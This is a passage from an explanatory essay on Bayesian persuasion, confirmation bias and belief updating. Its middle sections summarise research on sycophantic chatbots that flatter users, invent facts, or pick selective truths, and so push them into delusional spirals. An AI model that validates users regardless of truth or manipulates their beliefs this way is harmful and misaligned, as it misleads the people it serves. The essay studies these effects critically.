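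The prosecutor benefits because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 gets him a conviction. If she instead set sentences in proportion to her belief, the average sentence would be the same whatever he investigated.

By her own standard, the judge does no worse by following the prosecutor's reports than by acquitting everybody. Either way, she reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100, although following the reports sends 30 innocent people to prison. Her threshold determines how many innocent people the prosecutor can get convicted. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, his best investigation would win 33 convictions, and three of those people would be innocent.

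Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor, who has to publish every result, does at least as well as he would in any other communication game with the same judge, including games in which he can lie. If he could bury results and the judge knew it, she would discount what he told her. The propagandist who forwarded only misleading studies did better than this limit allows because the policy makers mistook the studies for a fair sample, so he could shift their average belief.

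The theory also bears on whether two hundred messages do more than one. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025), a sender never gains by releasing information in steps to a Bayesian listener of this kind. The paper shows that the sender can gain in several settings when the listener's updating rule distorts the Bayesian answer. To achieve more than a single well-designed message, a long campaign may therefore need a listener who is biased or has false assumptions about the source.

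### A judge with a bias

One might expect any departure from Bayes' rule to help the sender. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it can also hurt him. They study rules under which the listener's belief is always some fixed function of the belief that Bayes' rule would give. One simple family is

belief = (1 − c) × Bayesian belief + c × pull,

where c is the strength of the bias and the pull is a belief that attracts the listener. If the pull is the listener's starting belief, she under-reacts to all evidence. If it is certainty in whatever she already thinks more likely, she has a kind of confirmation bias.

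The constructed table applies this formula to the judge with c = 0.3, assuming that the prosecutor knows her bias and chooses the investigation that serves him best given that bias.

| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Pulled towards her starting belief of 0.3 | 51 | 21 | 79 |
| Pulled towards innocence, which she already favours | 42 | 12 | 88 |
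| Pulled towards guilt | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Confirmation bias improves this judge's verdicts. Because she is harder to convince, the prosecutor has to run a more accurate investigation. But above c = 0.5 no evidence could persuade her, and all 30 guilty people would go free. The judge in the last row favours the prosecution so strongly that even an uninformative investigation moves her from 0.3 to 0.51, which is enough to convince her.

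De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern with a firm that designs a free trial for a customer. A customer with a moderate bias against the product can be better off on average than a rational one, because the firm has to limit its recommendations to cases where the product is a good match. A bias in favour of the product can lead the customer to buy after a message that contains no information.

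They also prove that, for a large class of these rules, a sender can't rank two different rules without knowing what he and the listener want. In one example, an employee, Abe, gathers evidence for a manager who can give a new venture to him, to his colleague Bob or to nobody. Abe gains only if he gets the venture and it is good, but the manager prefers Bob if she becomes too confident in it. Abe's expected payoff is 0.25 with a Bayesian manager and 0.30 with one who under-reacts slightly, because he can then tell her more of the truth without losing the job.

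A listener who counts copies as independent evidence gives the sender much more power. The man makes this mistake when he counts the doctor's three messages as three reports. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a sender can get close to his best possible outcome against such a listener by splitting his message into enough parts.

The method doesn't cover Rabin and Schrag's misreading rule. Their agent misreads contrary signals only some of the time, so its belief is not a fixed function of the Bayesian belief. A modeller who uses that rule has to simulate the biased and unbiased listeners separately.

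### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Even a source with no aim or plan, unlike the prosecutor, can distort a Bayesian's beliefs just by agreeing with her. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what its user says, whether or not it is true. Many people suspect that it causes delusional spiralling, in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief over a long series of conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to test whether this requires any fault in the user's reasoning.

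In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that vaccines are safe, she says they are 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot then privately draws two facts, each pointing to the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π it responds sycophantically, reporting whatever will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing a fact. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

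Chandra and colleagues started every user at 0.5 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever a user reached at least 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, even if her confidence later fell.

The first simulated user is naive and believes that the chatbot is always impartial. If it is in fact impartial, she very rarely spirals. She needs twelve more misleading facts than correct ones to reach 99 per cent confidence in the false claim, and the chance of that ever happening is (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8 per cent. The rate of spiralling is significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches 50 per cent at π = 1, where the chatbot's replies depend only on what she says and carry no information about the truth.

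The reason becomes clear when the user is already nearly certain of the falsehood and so almost always states it. With θ for the accuracy of a fact, the chance that the next message supports her is

π + (1 − π)(1 − θ) = (1 − θ) + πθ.

This is Rabin and Schrag's misreading formula, with the sycophancy rate in place of the misreading rate. The threshold is also the same: for θ = 0.6, a firmly held false belief grows stronger on average when the rate is above 0.17. A sycophantic source can therefore strengthen an unbiased listener's false belief, just as confirmation bias can when the source is honest.

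To separate the effects of sycophancy and fabrication, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above 0.

They then tried two remedies. One was a truthful chatbot, which can choose between its two facts but can't invent any. Naive users spiralled less often with it, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two facts supports it 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). By the same reasoning as before, a firmly held false belief then grows on average only when π exceeds about 0.42. If the chatbot could choose among five facts, the threshold would fall to 0.19, almost as low as for a chatbot that lies. A ban on false statements therefore protects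 a naive user less when the chatbot has more facts to choose from.

The other remedy was to inform the user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She starts out thinking every value of π equally likely, and updates her beliefs about the claim and about π together. This lowered the rate of spirals at every π. With the fabricating chatbot, the rate was significantly above the baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it fell as π rose from 0.6, because she can quickly detect a source that nearly always agrees. Her belief in the claim then stays close to 0.5, so she avoids the delusion but learns little.

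With the truthful chatbot, an informed user's risk kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. It was also higher than with the fabricating chatbot, the reverse of the result for naive users. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge, who also knows the sender's strategy. The comparison also implies a limit on the harm. Suppose 2,000 informed users start at 0.5 on a claim that is true for half of them and false for the other half, and their chatbots vary in sycophancy just as they assume. Because their assumptions are correct, at least 99 in 100 of those who become 99 per cent confident in the claim must be right. At most 1,000 can be right, so at most about ten of the 1,000 for whom the claim is false can become that confident. Averaged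 over the possible values of π, an informed user's risk can't exceed about 1 per cent, although it can be higher at a particular value. Chandra and colleagues answer that small increases matter at scale, quoting the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

The naive user can go wrong half the time, but only because she is certain of something false about her source. She updates as an ideal Bayesian would, but a sensible person would allow for some chance of flattery. The informed user is therefore the stricter control, and for her the effect is real but small.

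Real users may be less well protected than the informed user in the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The model also leaves out praise. In the conversations examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. Such praise may influence people in ways that have little to do with evidence.

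*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* extends the model. It multiplies how strongly the chatbot echoes the user by her susceptibility to flattery, meaning how much she enjoys it. When neither view has a natural advantage, the user can become trapped only if this product exceeds 2r, where r is the rate at which she would drift between the two views without the chatbot. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1. With an echo of 2, a susceptibility of 0.4 gives 0.8, so she can't become trapped, while 0.6 gives 1.2, so she can. The paper defines an informed user as one whose susceptibility is close to zero, which makes her nearly immune by assumption. Chandra and colleagues instead use what the user knows to derive how well she is protected, and find that the protection is incomplete.

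The same paper proposes a practical test for sycophancy. The user starts separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and checks whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence. The man could test the doctor the same way if a friend were willing to ask her as a sceptic.

### Growing surer without learning

Batista and Griffiths reach a related result with a chatbot that picks typical examples of what the user believes, not the most persuasive ones. The user draws a hypothesis h* from her current beliefs and states it. The chatbot then generates an example d that would be likely if h* were true. She takes it for a sample from the real world and applies Bayes' rule. Her average belief in any hypothesis h after one exchange is

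sum over d of P(h | d) × [sum over h* of P(d | h*) × P(h*)].

The term in square brackets is P(d), the probability she herself would have given to seeing that example. It cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule and leaves P(h), her original belief, so the result does not depend on the truth.

In a constructed example, the man gives the supplement a 0.3 chance of working, and reviews have an accuracy of 0.75. He tells the chatbot 30 per cent of the time that the supplement works and otherwise that it doesn't, and the chatbot picks a review to match. He therefore sees a favourable review with probability 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. A favourable review raises his belief to 0.56 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.125. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.3.

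Over many rounds his belief still moves towards 0 or 1. Among many men like him, 30 per cent would end up certain that the supplement works and 70 per cent certain that it doesn't, whether or not it works. They would all have become certain without learning anything, but a survey of their average belief would show no change.

The man's average belief stays fixed only because the chatbot's examples are exactly as mixed as he expects. If it always sent a favourable review when he said the supplement worked and an unfavourable one when he said it didn't, his average belief would fall from 0.3 to about 0.26 after one exchange. Chandra and colleagues' fabricating chatbot behaves this way, and it amplifies whichever view the user already prefers.

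Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the other two. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot.

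| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction on sequences, but told to validate the participant | 11.8% | Not among the planned comparisons |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

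People given random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The difference of 23.6 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), although Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison. The default chatbot raised confidence slightly, while random examples lowered it sharply.

The comparison that most directly tests the theory gave a weaker result. People who saw confirming sequences found the rule less often than people who saw contradicting ones, but the difference was not significant (8.4 against 14.1 per cent, p = 0.143). People who used the default chatbot also did worse than those who saw contradicting sequences, but that difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Contradicting sequences may have helped less than random ones because the chatbot chose them to contradict one particular guess. Somebody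 who thinks the numbers go up in twos and then sees 2-8-14 can drop that guess and still believe that they have to go up in equal steps.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm. Their equivalence test for the two discovery rates allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the default chatbot's rate. The evidence on confidence is stronger, since the default and confirming chatbots both raised confidence, while the contradicting one lowered it by about 20 points.

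Drop-out rates also differed between groups. In the group with random examples, 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the group with confirming ones. People who found the random sequences baffling may have been more likely to leave. If about 16 per cent of that group also gave no final rule, and would all have failed to find the right one, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5 to about 25 per cent. That is still four times the default rate, so drop-out can't explain the main result, but it makes it less certain how far confidence fell.

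The chatbot's sequences fitted the true rule, so these effects don't require false information. Batista and Griffiths' theory doesn't require a biased listener either, but the participants may have had biases of their own. Those biases were presumably the same across all five groups, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the examples but doesn't show whether the participants' biases contributed. The experiment also used only three rounds of a low-stakes puzzle, so it can't show what happens over hundreds of conversations about something people care about.

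### When polarisation is rational

If unbiased people can become certain of opposite conclusions, polarisation alone doesn't prove a bias. Chandra and colleagues place their model in a line of research showing that ideal Bayesian reasoning can produce polarisation and echo chambers (e.g. Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014; Dorst, 2023).

A constructed example shows how the same news can move two Bayesians' beliefs in opposite directions. Ana and Ben both give the supplement a 0.5 chance of working when they hear that a regulator is investigating it. They agree that an honest regulator investigates 60 per cent of useless products and 20 per cent of useful ones. They also agree that a regulator in the pay of drug companies investigates 20 per cent of useless products and 60 per cent of useful ones, to protect those companies from competition. Ana thinks the regulator is honest with probability 0.9,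 and Ben with probability 0.2. For Ana, the news has a probability of 0.24 if the supplement works and 0.56 if it doesn't, so her belief that it works falls to 0.30. For Ben, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.28, so his belief rises to 0.65.

Neither of them has updated incorrectly, though at least one is badly wrong about the regulator. A manipulator could exploit this without mentioning the supplement. If the doctor persuades Ben that regulators are corrupt, each later investigation will raise his belief in the supplement, even if she isn't there.

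This defence of polarisation has a limit, because Bayesians can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If there had been no investigation, Ana's belief would have risen to 0.63 and Ben's would have fallen to 0.40. Each person's possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome seemed beforehand, average exactly 0.5. Somebody who becomes more convinced whichever way the news turns out is violating Bayes' rule, even if they make unusual assumptions about the source.

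Some of the classic evidence looks like this forbidden pattern. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, for example, students reported hardening their views after either study. But those were only self-reports, and Guess and Coppock mostly found that people's views moved with the evidence, so rational polarisation may explain something that happens less often than either side of the debate has supposed. Rational polarisation fits Darley and Gross's experiment less well, because the experimenters had planted the students' expectations.

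### What the bias adds

A modeller can measure what the bias adds by varying the source and the listener separately. Suppose, in a final constructed example, that the supplement does nothing and each piece of evidence has an accuracy of 0.75. The man starts undecided and receives an honest first signal. After that, whenever he leans one way, his source replaces a contrary report with a supporting one at rate π, and he misreads any contrary report that remains at rate q. He knows about neither. A contrary report then has its proper effect with probability (1 − π)(1 − q), and a false belief grows stronger on average when

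(1 − π)(1 − q) < 1/(2θ),

which is 2/3 here. The table gives the chance that he ends up permanently certain of the falsehood.

| | No bias (q = 0) | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest source (π = 0) | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| π = 0.3 | 0 | 14% | 19% |
| π = 0.5 | 13% | 19% | 22% |

At a rate of 0.3, neither the sycophancy nor the bias causes any permanent error alone, but together they cause it 14 per cent of the time. That 14 per cent can't be meaningfully divided between them, because removing either one removes all of it. At rates of 0.5, either is harmful alone, and adding the other raises the risk by much less than 13 points. The effect of the bias therefore depends on how much the source already distorts the evidence, so a modeller who runs the control at only one level of manipulation could conclude that the bias matters a great deal or hardly at all.

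Information about the source helps an unbiased man more than the table suggests. If he knew that π was 0.5, he would realise that any contrary report must be genuine, while a supporting one might be flattery. He should therefore lower his log-odds by 1.10 for a contrary report but raise them by only 0.34 for a supporting one. With these weights, his log-odds for a false belief fall by 0.20 per report on average, so he eventually reaches the truth. However, a warning about the source would not correct a listener's own misreading of the reports.

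Authority bias affects whether he makes that correction. He might suspect a stranger who always agreed with him, but take the same agreement from a doctor as a professional opinion. He would then be like Chandra and colleagues' naive user, who applies Bayes' rule correctly to messages he should have discounted.

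## Fitting the model to people

Whether a flattering source can trap the man permanently depends on his misreading rate, and the values used so far have been illustrative. To estimate the actual rate, a modeller needs data from people. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed answers most probable.

In a constructed example, an experimenter shows the man 40 records of nights on which the supplement failed, and he classifies 14 of them as successes. If he misreads each record independently at rate q, the probability of those particular answers is

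q^14 × (1 − q)^26,

which is highest at q = 14/40 = 0.35. With only 40 records, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.50. At a signal accuracy of 0.75, the threshold for permanent error is 0.33. The experiment can't tell which side of it the man is on, and the experimenter would need about 3,000 records to distinguish 0.35 from 0.33.

More data helps only if the rule is right, because a modeller who fits the wrong rule can get a precise estimate of a bias that people don't have.

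### Updating twice on the same belief

In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) propose a rule they call double updating. Some signals clearly favour one hypothesis and others are ambiguous. The agent uses its current belief to decide which hypothesis an ambiguous signal probably favours, stores only that interpretation, and updates on it as if the signal had been clear. The teacher with the muddled exam answer made the same mistake. The rule also offers a reason for the misreading that Rabin and Schrag simply assumed.

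In their worked example, two people see the same ten signals about a claim, of which three are clearly in favour, two are clearly against and five are ambiguous. Clear signals are right with probability θ = 2/3. One person initially gives the claim a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.25. If both ignored the ambiguous signals, which carry no information, they would finish at 0.86 and 0.40. Under double updating, the first person counts eight signals in favour and two against, and finishes above 0.99. The second counts three in favour and seven against, and finishes at 0.02. Permanent error becomes possible when the share of ambiguous signals exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), which is the same threshold as Rabin and Schrag's.

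Fryer and colleagues argue that it can be sensible to interpret ambiguous signals according to one's present belief. A parent, for example, has to decide on the spot whether to step in, and may later remember how often they did so but not how unclear each case was. Relying on present belief is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about the next few decisions, but someone more patient does better by classifying ambiguous signals at random at first and relying on their belief later.

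The rule has different long-run effects when the agent estimates a quantity instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Suppose the man's first guess is that the supplement gives him 20 extra minutes of sleep, the truth is 0, and each night's evidence is as reliable as his guess. A Bayesian's first guess would gradually lose all its weight. Under double updating, the man's first guess keeps half its weight forever, so he ends up at about 10 minutes on average. Two people with different first guesses would close half the gap between them and then stop, whereas the two people in the yes-or-no example moved apart.

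To test the rule, Fryer and colleagues recruited 608 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The topics were whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity is warming the planet. On each topic, participants stated their belief on a scale from −8 to 8, read six summaries of published research, rated what each one showed, and stated their belief again. The main strength of this design is that participants reported their interpretation of each summary separately from their belief.

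People's starting beliefs slightly biased their readings towards what they already believed. Each extra point of belief shifted a reading by between 0.05 and 0.13 points, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by one or two points over the same summary. The effect was no stronger for ambiguous summaries than for clear ones, which does not fit well with a theory about ambiguity. Fryer and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult because it is unclear how a step from 5 to 7 compares with a step from 0 to 1.

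Fryer and colleagues also found that people mostly distorted evidence on their own side. Among participants who leaned towards a human cause of warming, each extra point of belief raised the reading of favourable summaries by 0.28 points but had no detectable effect on the reading of unfavourable ones. They think their sample may be too small to settle which side people distort, but the answer affects what the man believes in the long run. Under Rabin and Schrag's rule, he misreads contrary signals. If he instead counts each supporting signal *k* times and reads contrary signals correctly, a false belief strengthens on average only when *k* exceeds θ/(1 − θ), which is 3 at θ = 0.75. Mild exaggeration would therefore delay him in reaching the truth but not prevent it.

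On average, participants read each set of summaries as close to neutral, so anyone who simply weighed them should have finished no further from neutral than they began. However, 22.9 per cent finished further away on warming, 31.3 per cent did so on the death penalty, and 45.6 per cent did so on at least one of the two. That means 8.6 per cent moved away from neutral on both topics, compared with the 7.2 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Moving away on one topic therefore hardly predicted moving away on the other. This looks more like noise, or a reaction to a particular topic, than a fixed personal trait, which is a reason not to give each simulated person a single bias for all subjects.

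Like Lord and his colleagues, Fryer and colleagues had no control group and did not set participants' starting beliefs. They concede that no experiment can rule out Bayesian updating entirely, since some elaborate enough set of prior assumptions would justify any answer.

### Learning at two rates

Many more estimates come from experiments in which people learn by trial and error which of two symbols pays more often. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, showed 20 people only the outcome of the symbol they had chosen, and showed another 20 the outcomes of both symbols. In the standard model, a learner keeps a value Q for each symbol, which is the reward it expects from it. After an outcome R, the value changes by

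new Q = Q + α × (R − Q),

where α is the learning rate. Palminteri and colleagues let the rate depend on whether the outcome supports the choice. A confirming outcome is one that is better than expected for the chosen symbol or worse than expected for the rejected one.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for the rest, and that a symbol pays either 1 or 0. If a chosen symbol has a value of 0.5, a win raises it to 0.65 and a loss then lowers it only to 0.585, still above where it started. If both symbols pay half the time and the learner sees both outcomes but always chooses the same one, that symbol's value will average 0.75 in the long run and the other's 0.25. If the symbols were two identical products, the learner would value the one they chose first three times as highly as the other.

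A model with these two rates fitted the people who saw both outcomes better than a model with four separate rates or one that distinguished only good news from bad. Palminteri and colleagues measured the bias by dividing the difference between the two rates by their sum. A value of 0.5 means the confirming rate is three times the other. When people saw only their own outcomes, the bias averaged 0.76 in the more biased half of the group and 0.11 in the less biased half. When people saw both outcomes, the averages were 0.72 and 0.36.

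A rate for learning about symbols may not apply to beliefs about vaccines or supplements. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that the two kinds of learning share the same distortions, because the asymmetry in learning rates appears across contexts and species. But in the four experiments in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, people learned at unequal rates when they had chosen freely but not when the experimenter had chosen for them. If that carries over to sleep remedies, a doctor who lets the man pick her product from a shelf would bias his later learning more than one who orders him to take it.

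### When repetition looks like bias

People may also repeat a choice just because they made it before, regardless of the result, which psychologists call perseveration. It matters for manipulation because a man who buys the same supplement out of habit may have an accurate belief about it, and he would respond normally to evidence against it.

To include the habit, modellers keep a running record C of how often the learner has recently chosen each option. The learner then chooses between A and B with

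log-odds of choosing A = β × (Q_A − Q_B) + φ × (C_A − C_B),

where β is the influence of the learned values and φ the strength of the habit. If a modeller leaves out the second term and fits the rest to habitual but unbiased learners, the learning rates come out unequal, because overweighting good outcomes is the only way the model can reproduce so much repetition.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested this in a web experiment with 143 people in each feedback condition. They found confirmation bias when they fitted the model without a habit. The bias disappeared when they added a habit that built up gradually over several choices, but not when the habit depended only on the last choice, which was the version that Palminteri and colleagues had considered. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed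 two older datasets and confirmed the unequal rates in only one.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), a reply by the original researchers, reanalysed 126,192 choices by 363 people in nine experiments. Adding a gradual habit to the model made the bias significantly smaller, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and when all nine were combined.

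Even the combined model can show confirmation bias where there is none. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, used parameters fitted to the participants in ten published experiments to simulate learners who had habits but equal learning rates. Fitting the combined model to these simulated learners produced apparent confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. One cause was the common practice of assuming in advance that the habit is probably weak, which leads to underestimating the habit and counting the leftover repetition as bias. But the false bias persisted without that assumption, and in one common design it took about 7,000 choices per dataset to vanish, while the experiments typically had 200 to 400.

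Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared each experiment's estimate with the range of false estimates that unbiased learners would produce. By this stricter test, five of the ten experiments showed a significant difference between the two learning rates. Pooling all ten still gave clear evidence of a real difference of around 0.1. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) also cites a meta-analysis that detected both unequal learning and habit in people. The bias is probably real but smaller than the early estimates, and the estimate for any one person is very uncertain.

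A rational learner can also look biased. A Bayesian who is estimating how often a symbol pays, and who starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, should learn less from each new outcome as evidence accumulates. The correct learning rate after *t* outcomes is 1/(*t* + 3), which is 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/23 after twenty. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) simulated such learners and fitted the usual model, which assumes constant rates. The fitted rates showed confirmation bias, although the simulated learners had none. Both confirmation bias and a falling learning rate make people switch less often than a learner with one constant rate would, and the fitted model can represent this only as confirmation bias.

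### One small change, three explanations

The same difficulty arises with beliefs. In a constructed example, three customers each give the supplement a 0.80 chance of helping the next person who tries it. The doctor's rival then shows them notes on 20 users, of whom it helped eight, and each customer's belief falls to 0.75. If a customer holds the starting belief as firmly as if it rested on *n* earlier users, Bayes' rule gives

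new belief = (*n* × 0.80 + 8) / (*n* + 20).

With *n* = 20, the belief should have fallen to 0.60. The first customer has a strong prior, worth 140 users, so the belief falls only to (112 + 8)/160 = 0.75. The second has a prior worth 20 users but distrusts the rival, and counts the 20 users as about three. The third also has a prior worth 20 and trusts the rival, but misreads half of the 12 failures as successes. He therefore counts 14 successes, and his belief is again (16 + 14)/40 = 0.75.

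Surveying these customers before and after the notes won't distinguish them. Only the third has confirmation bias, while the first may simply know a lot and the second may be right about the rival. The table shows what other tests would reveal.

| Test | Strong prior | Distrust | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the rival's notes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Number helped, when asked what the notes showed | 8 | 8 | 14 |
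| Belief after the same notes from a fully trusted source | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Belief after notes from the rival on 20 users, all helped | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Belief after ten sets of notes like the first | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

To separate the three explanations, an experiment would first create the starting belief by showing everybody the same number of earlier cases. It would then randomly vary who supplies the new evidence and which side it supports, ask people what each item showed, and measure their belief after every item. The experimenter could pay people to report each item accurately, which would give them less reason to defend their opinion.

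Asking participants for their interpretation may change the result. Fryer and colleagues predict that people who must commit to an interpretation will polarise faster, because they store the interpretation and forget the ambiguity. The experimenter should therefore ask only a random half of the participants and check whether the two halves end up with different beliefs.

The explanation matters when forecasting a long campaign, as the last row of the table shows. With enough honest notes, the first two customers will approach the true rate of 0.40, but the misreader will settle at 0.70. Experiments on pain also raise the possibility of a lasting bias. According to *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, an uninformative cue about how much something will hurt should lose its influence as people learn. If the cue only changes how the pain feels, people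 still learn, but more slowly. If they also learn less from pain that contradicts the cue, its influence may never disappear and may even grow.

### How long experiments follow people

Experiments with chatbots can cover matters people care about, but they record far fewer exchanges per person than experiments on reward learning, which record hundreds of choices about symbols that mean nothing to the participants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single AI reply, which either affirmed what they had done or reflected what most people thought of it. In the other, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

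The paper concludes that sycophancy weakens people's intentions to act for others' benefit, such as by repairing a relationship, and encourages dependence on the AI. In the first study, the comparison replies followed majority opinion and were presumably often critical, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of hearing the other side. A modeller would need a third group that received no reply to separate the two effects.

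Sycophancy also seems to make people more confident in their views. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, as earlier evidence of this. Batista and Griffiths' own experiment lasted three rounds. In the experiments on persuasion and trust discussed earlier, Guess and Coppock followed up at least ten days after a single exposure, and Musaffar and colleagues' learned adversary played 25 rounds against each team. None of these experiments tracks a person's convictions through hundreds of exchanges with the same source.

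Short experiments are a poor guide to long campaigns because different rules for how people update their beliefs can predict the same results at first. Suppose, in another constructed example, that eight rounds with a chatbot raise the average belief in a claim from 0.50 to 0.60. People may be treating each message as new evidence, in which case every eight rounds multiply their odds by 1.5. Or they may be averaging their opinion with that of a chatbot that always states 0.70, in which case every eight rounds halve the gap between their belief and 0.70. After 24 rounds, the first rule gives 0.77 and the second 0.68. After 200, the first gives more than 0.9999 and the second 0.70. An experimenter who extended the study to 24 rounds and measured belief every eight would have a reasonable chance of telling the two rules apart.

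Measuring only people's beliefs would miss a loss of independence. At the end of each stage, the experimenter could also show people evidence of known accuracy from a source other than the chatbot and measure how much it changes their belief. If they respond less to such evidence in later stages, even though their belief beforehand is the same, the chatbot may have changed whom they trust but not yet what they think. A control group that talks to an honest chatbot for the same number of rounds would show how much of the drop comes from having learned something.

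### Language models as stand-ins for people

Two hundred rounds would be cheap to run if language models could replace participants. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, made an early attempt with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They gave ten simulated people names, backgrounds and opinions scored from −2 to 2, and had them exchange short messages in pairs for 100 steps. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy, had known answers.

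Without further instructions, the agents drifted towards the accurate answer whatever character they played. On false claims, their opinions started evenly spread and ended at an average of −1.33. On true claims, the final average was only 0.52, so the agents rejected falsehoods more readily than they accepted truths. A modeller who used them to study how a manipulator spreads a false belief would have underestimated the danger, at least for people who resist the facts.

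Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to have confirmation bias. In the strong version, they told the agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and completely dismiss the rest. Opinions stayed much more varied, which Chuang and colleagues describe as consistent with earlier mathematical models. But the agents had largely just followed the instruction. The spread of opinions started at 1.49 and, with the strong instruction, finished at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. This shows that a language model can act out a bias, but it provides no evidence about how strong the bias is in people.

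*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) later found a more human-like pattern in a language model that had not been told to produce one. The model performed a reward-learning task, and the rule with separate rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes fitted its choices better than a rule with four rates. The same was true of human participants and of another artificial agent trained to learn such tasks. But the problems with habit and falling learning rates also apply to these fits. Two learners can appear biased under the same model for different reasons, so a matching fit doesn't show that they will respond alike to a manipulator.

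A fairer test would run the same experiment on people and on simulated people, and compare the full distributions of answers. The simulation should also reproduce findings that don't fit a simple account, such as Guess and Coppock's finding that contrary reports moved participants at least as far as congenial ones. A language model's training data may include descriptions of famous experiments, so new tasks are better than Wason's or Lord's. If a simulation passes these tests over ten rounds, its results over two hundred are still extrapolation until there are human records of that length to compare them with.

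### A checklist for judging a published model

1. What would an unbiased agent do in this model, and what does it know about its source?
2. Do the data record the process that the formula describes, such as how people read each item or which items they opened?
3. Where do the parameter values come from? Invented values can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. For fitted values, check whether the whole confidence interval lies on one side of any threshold that matters.
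4. Did the researchers fit the same model to simulated unbiased agents, with as many observations per person as in the real data? If those agents come out biased too, only the excess counts.
5. Could a strong prior, justified distrust or plain habit explain the same answers? Look for random variation in the source and in the direction of the evidence.
6. Does the model let people differ from each other, and from one topic to the next? An average can match the data even when it describes hardly anybody.
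7. Does it predict anything it was not fitted to, such as new participants, a different source or later rounds?
8. Did the researchers run the same manipulator against an unbiased listener who knows how it chooses its messages, and at more than one level of manipulation?
9. Does the result survive a small change in the rule, such as overlooking contrary evidence instead of misreading it, or giving distant opinions a tiny influence instead of none?
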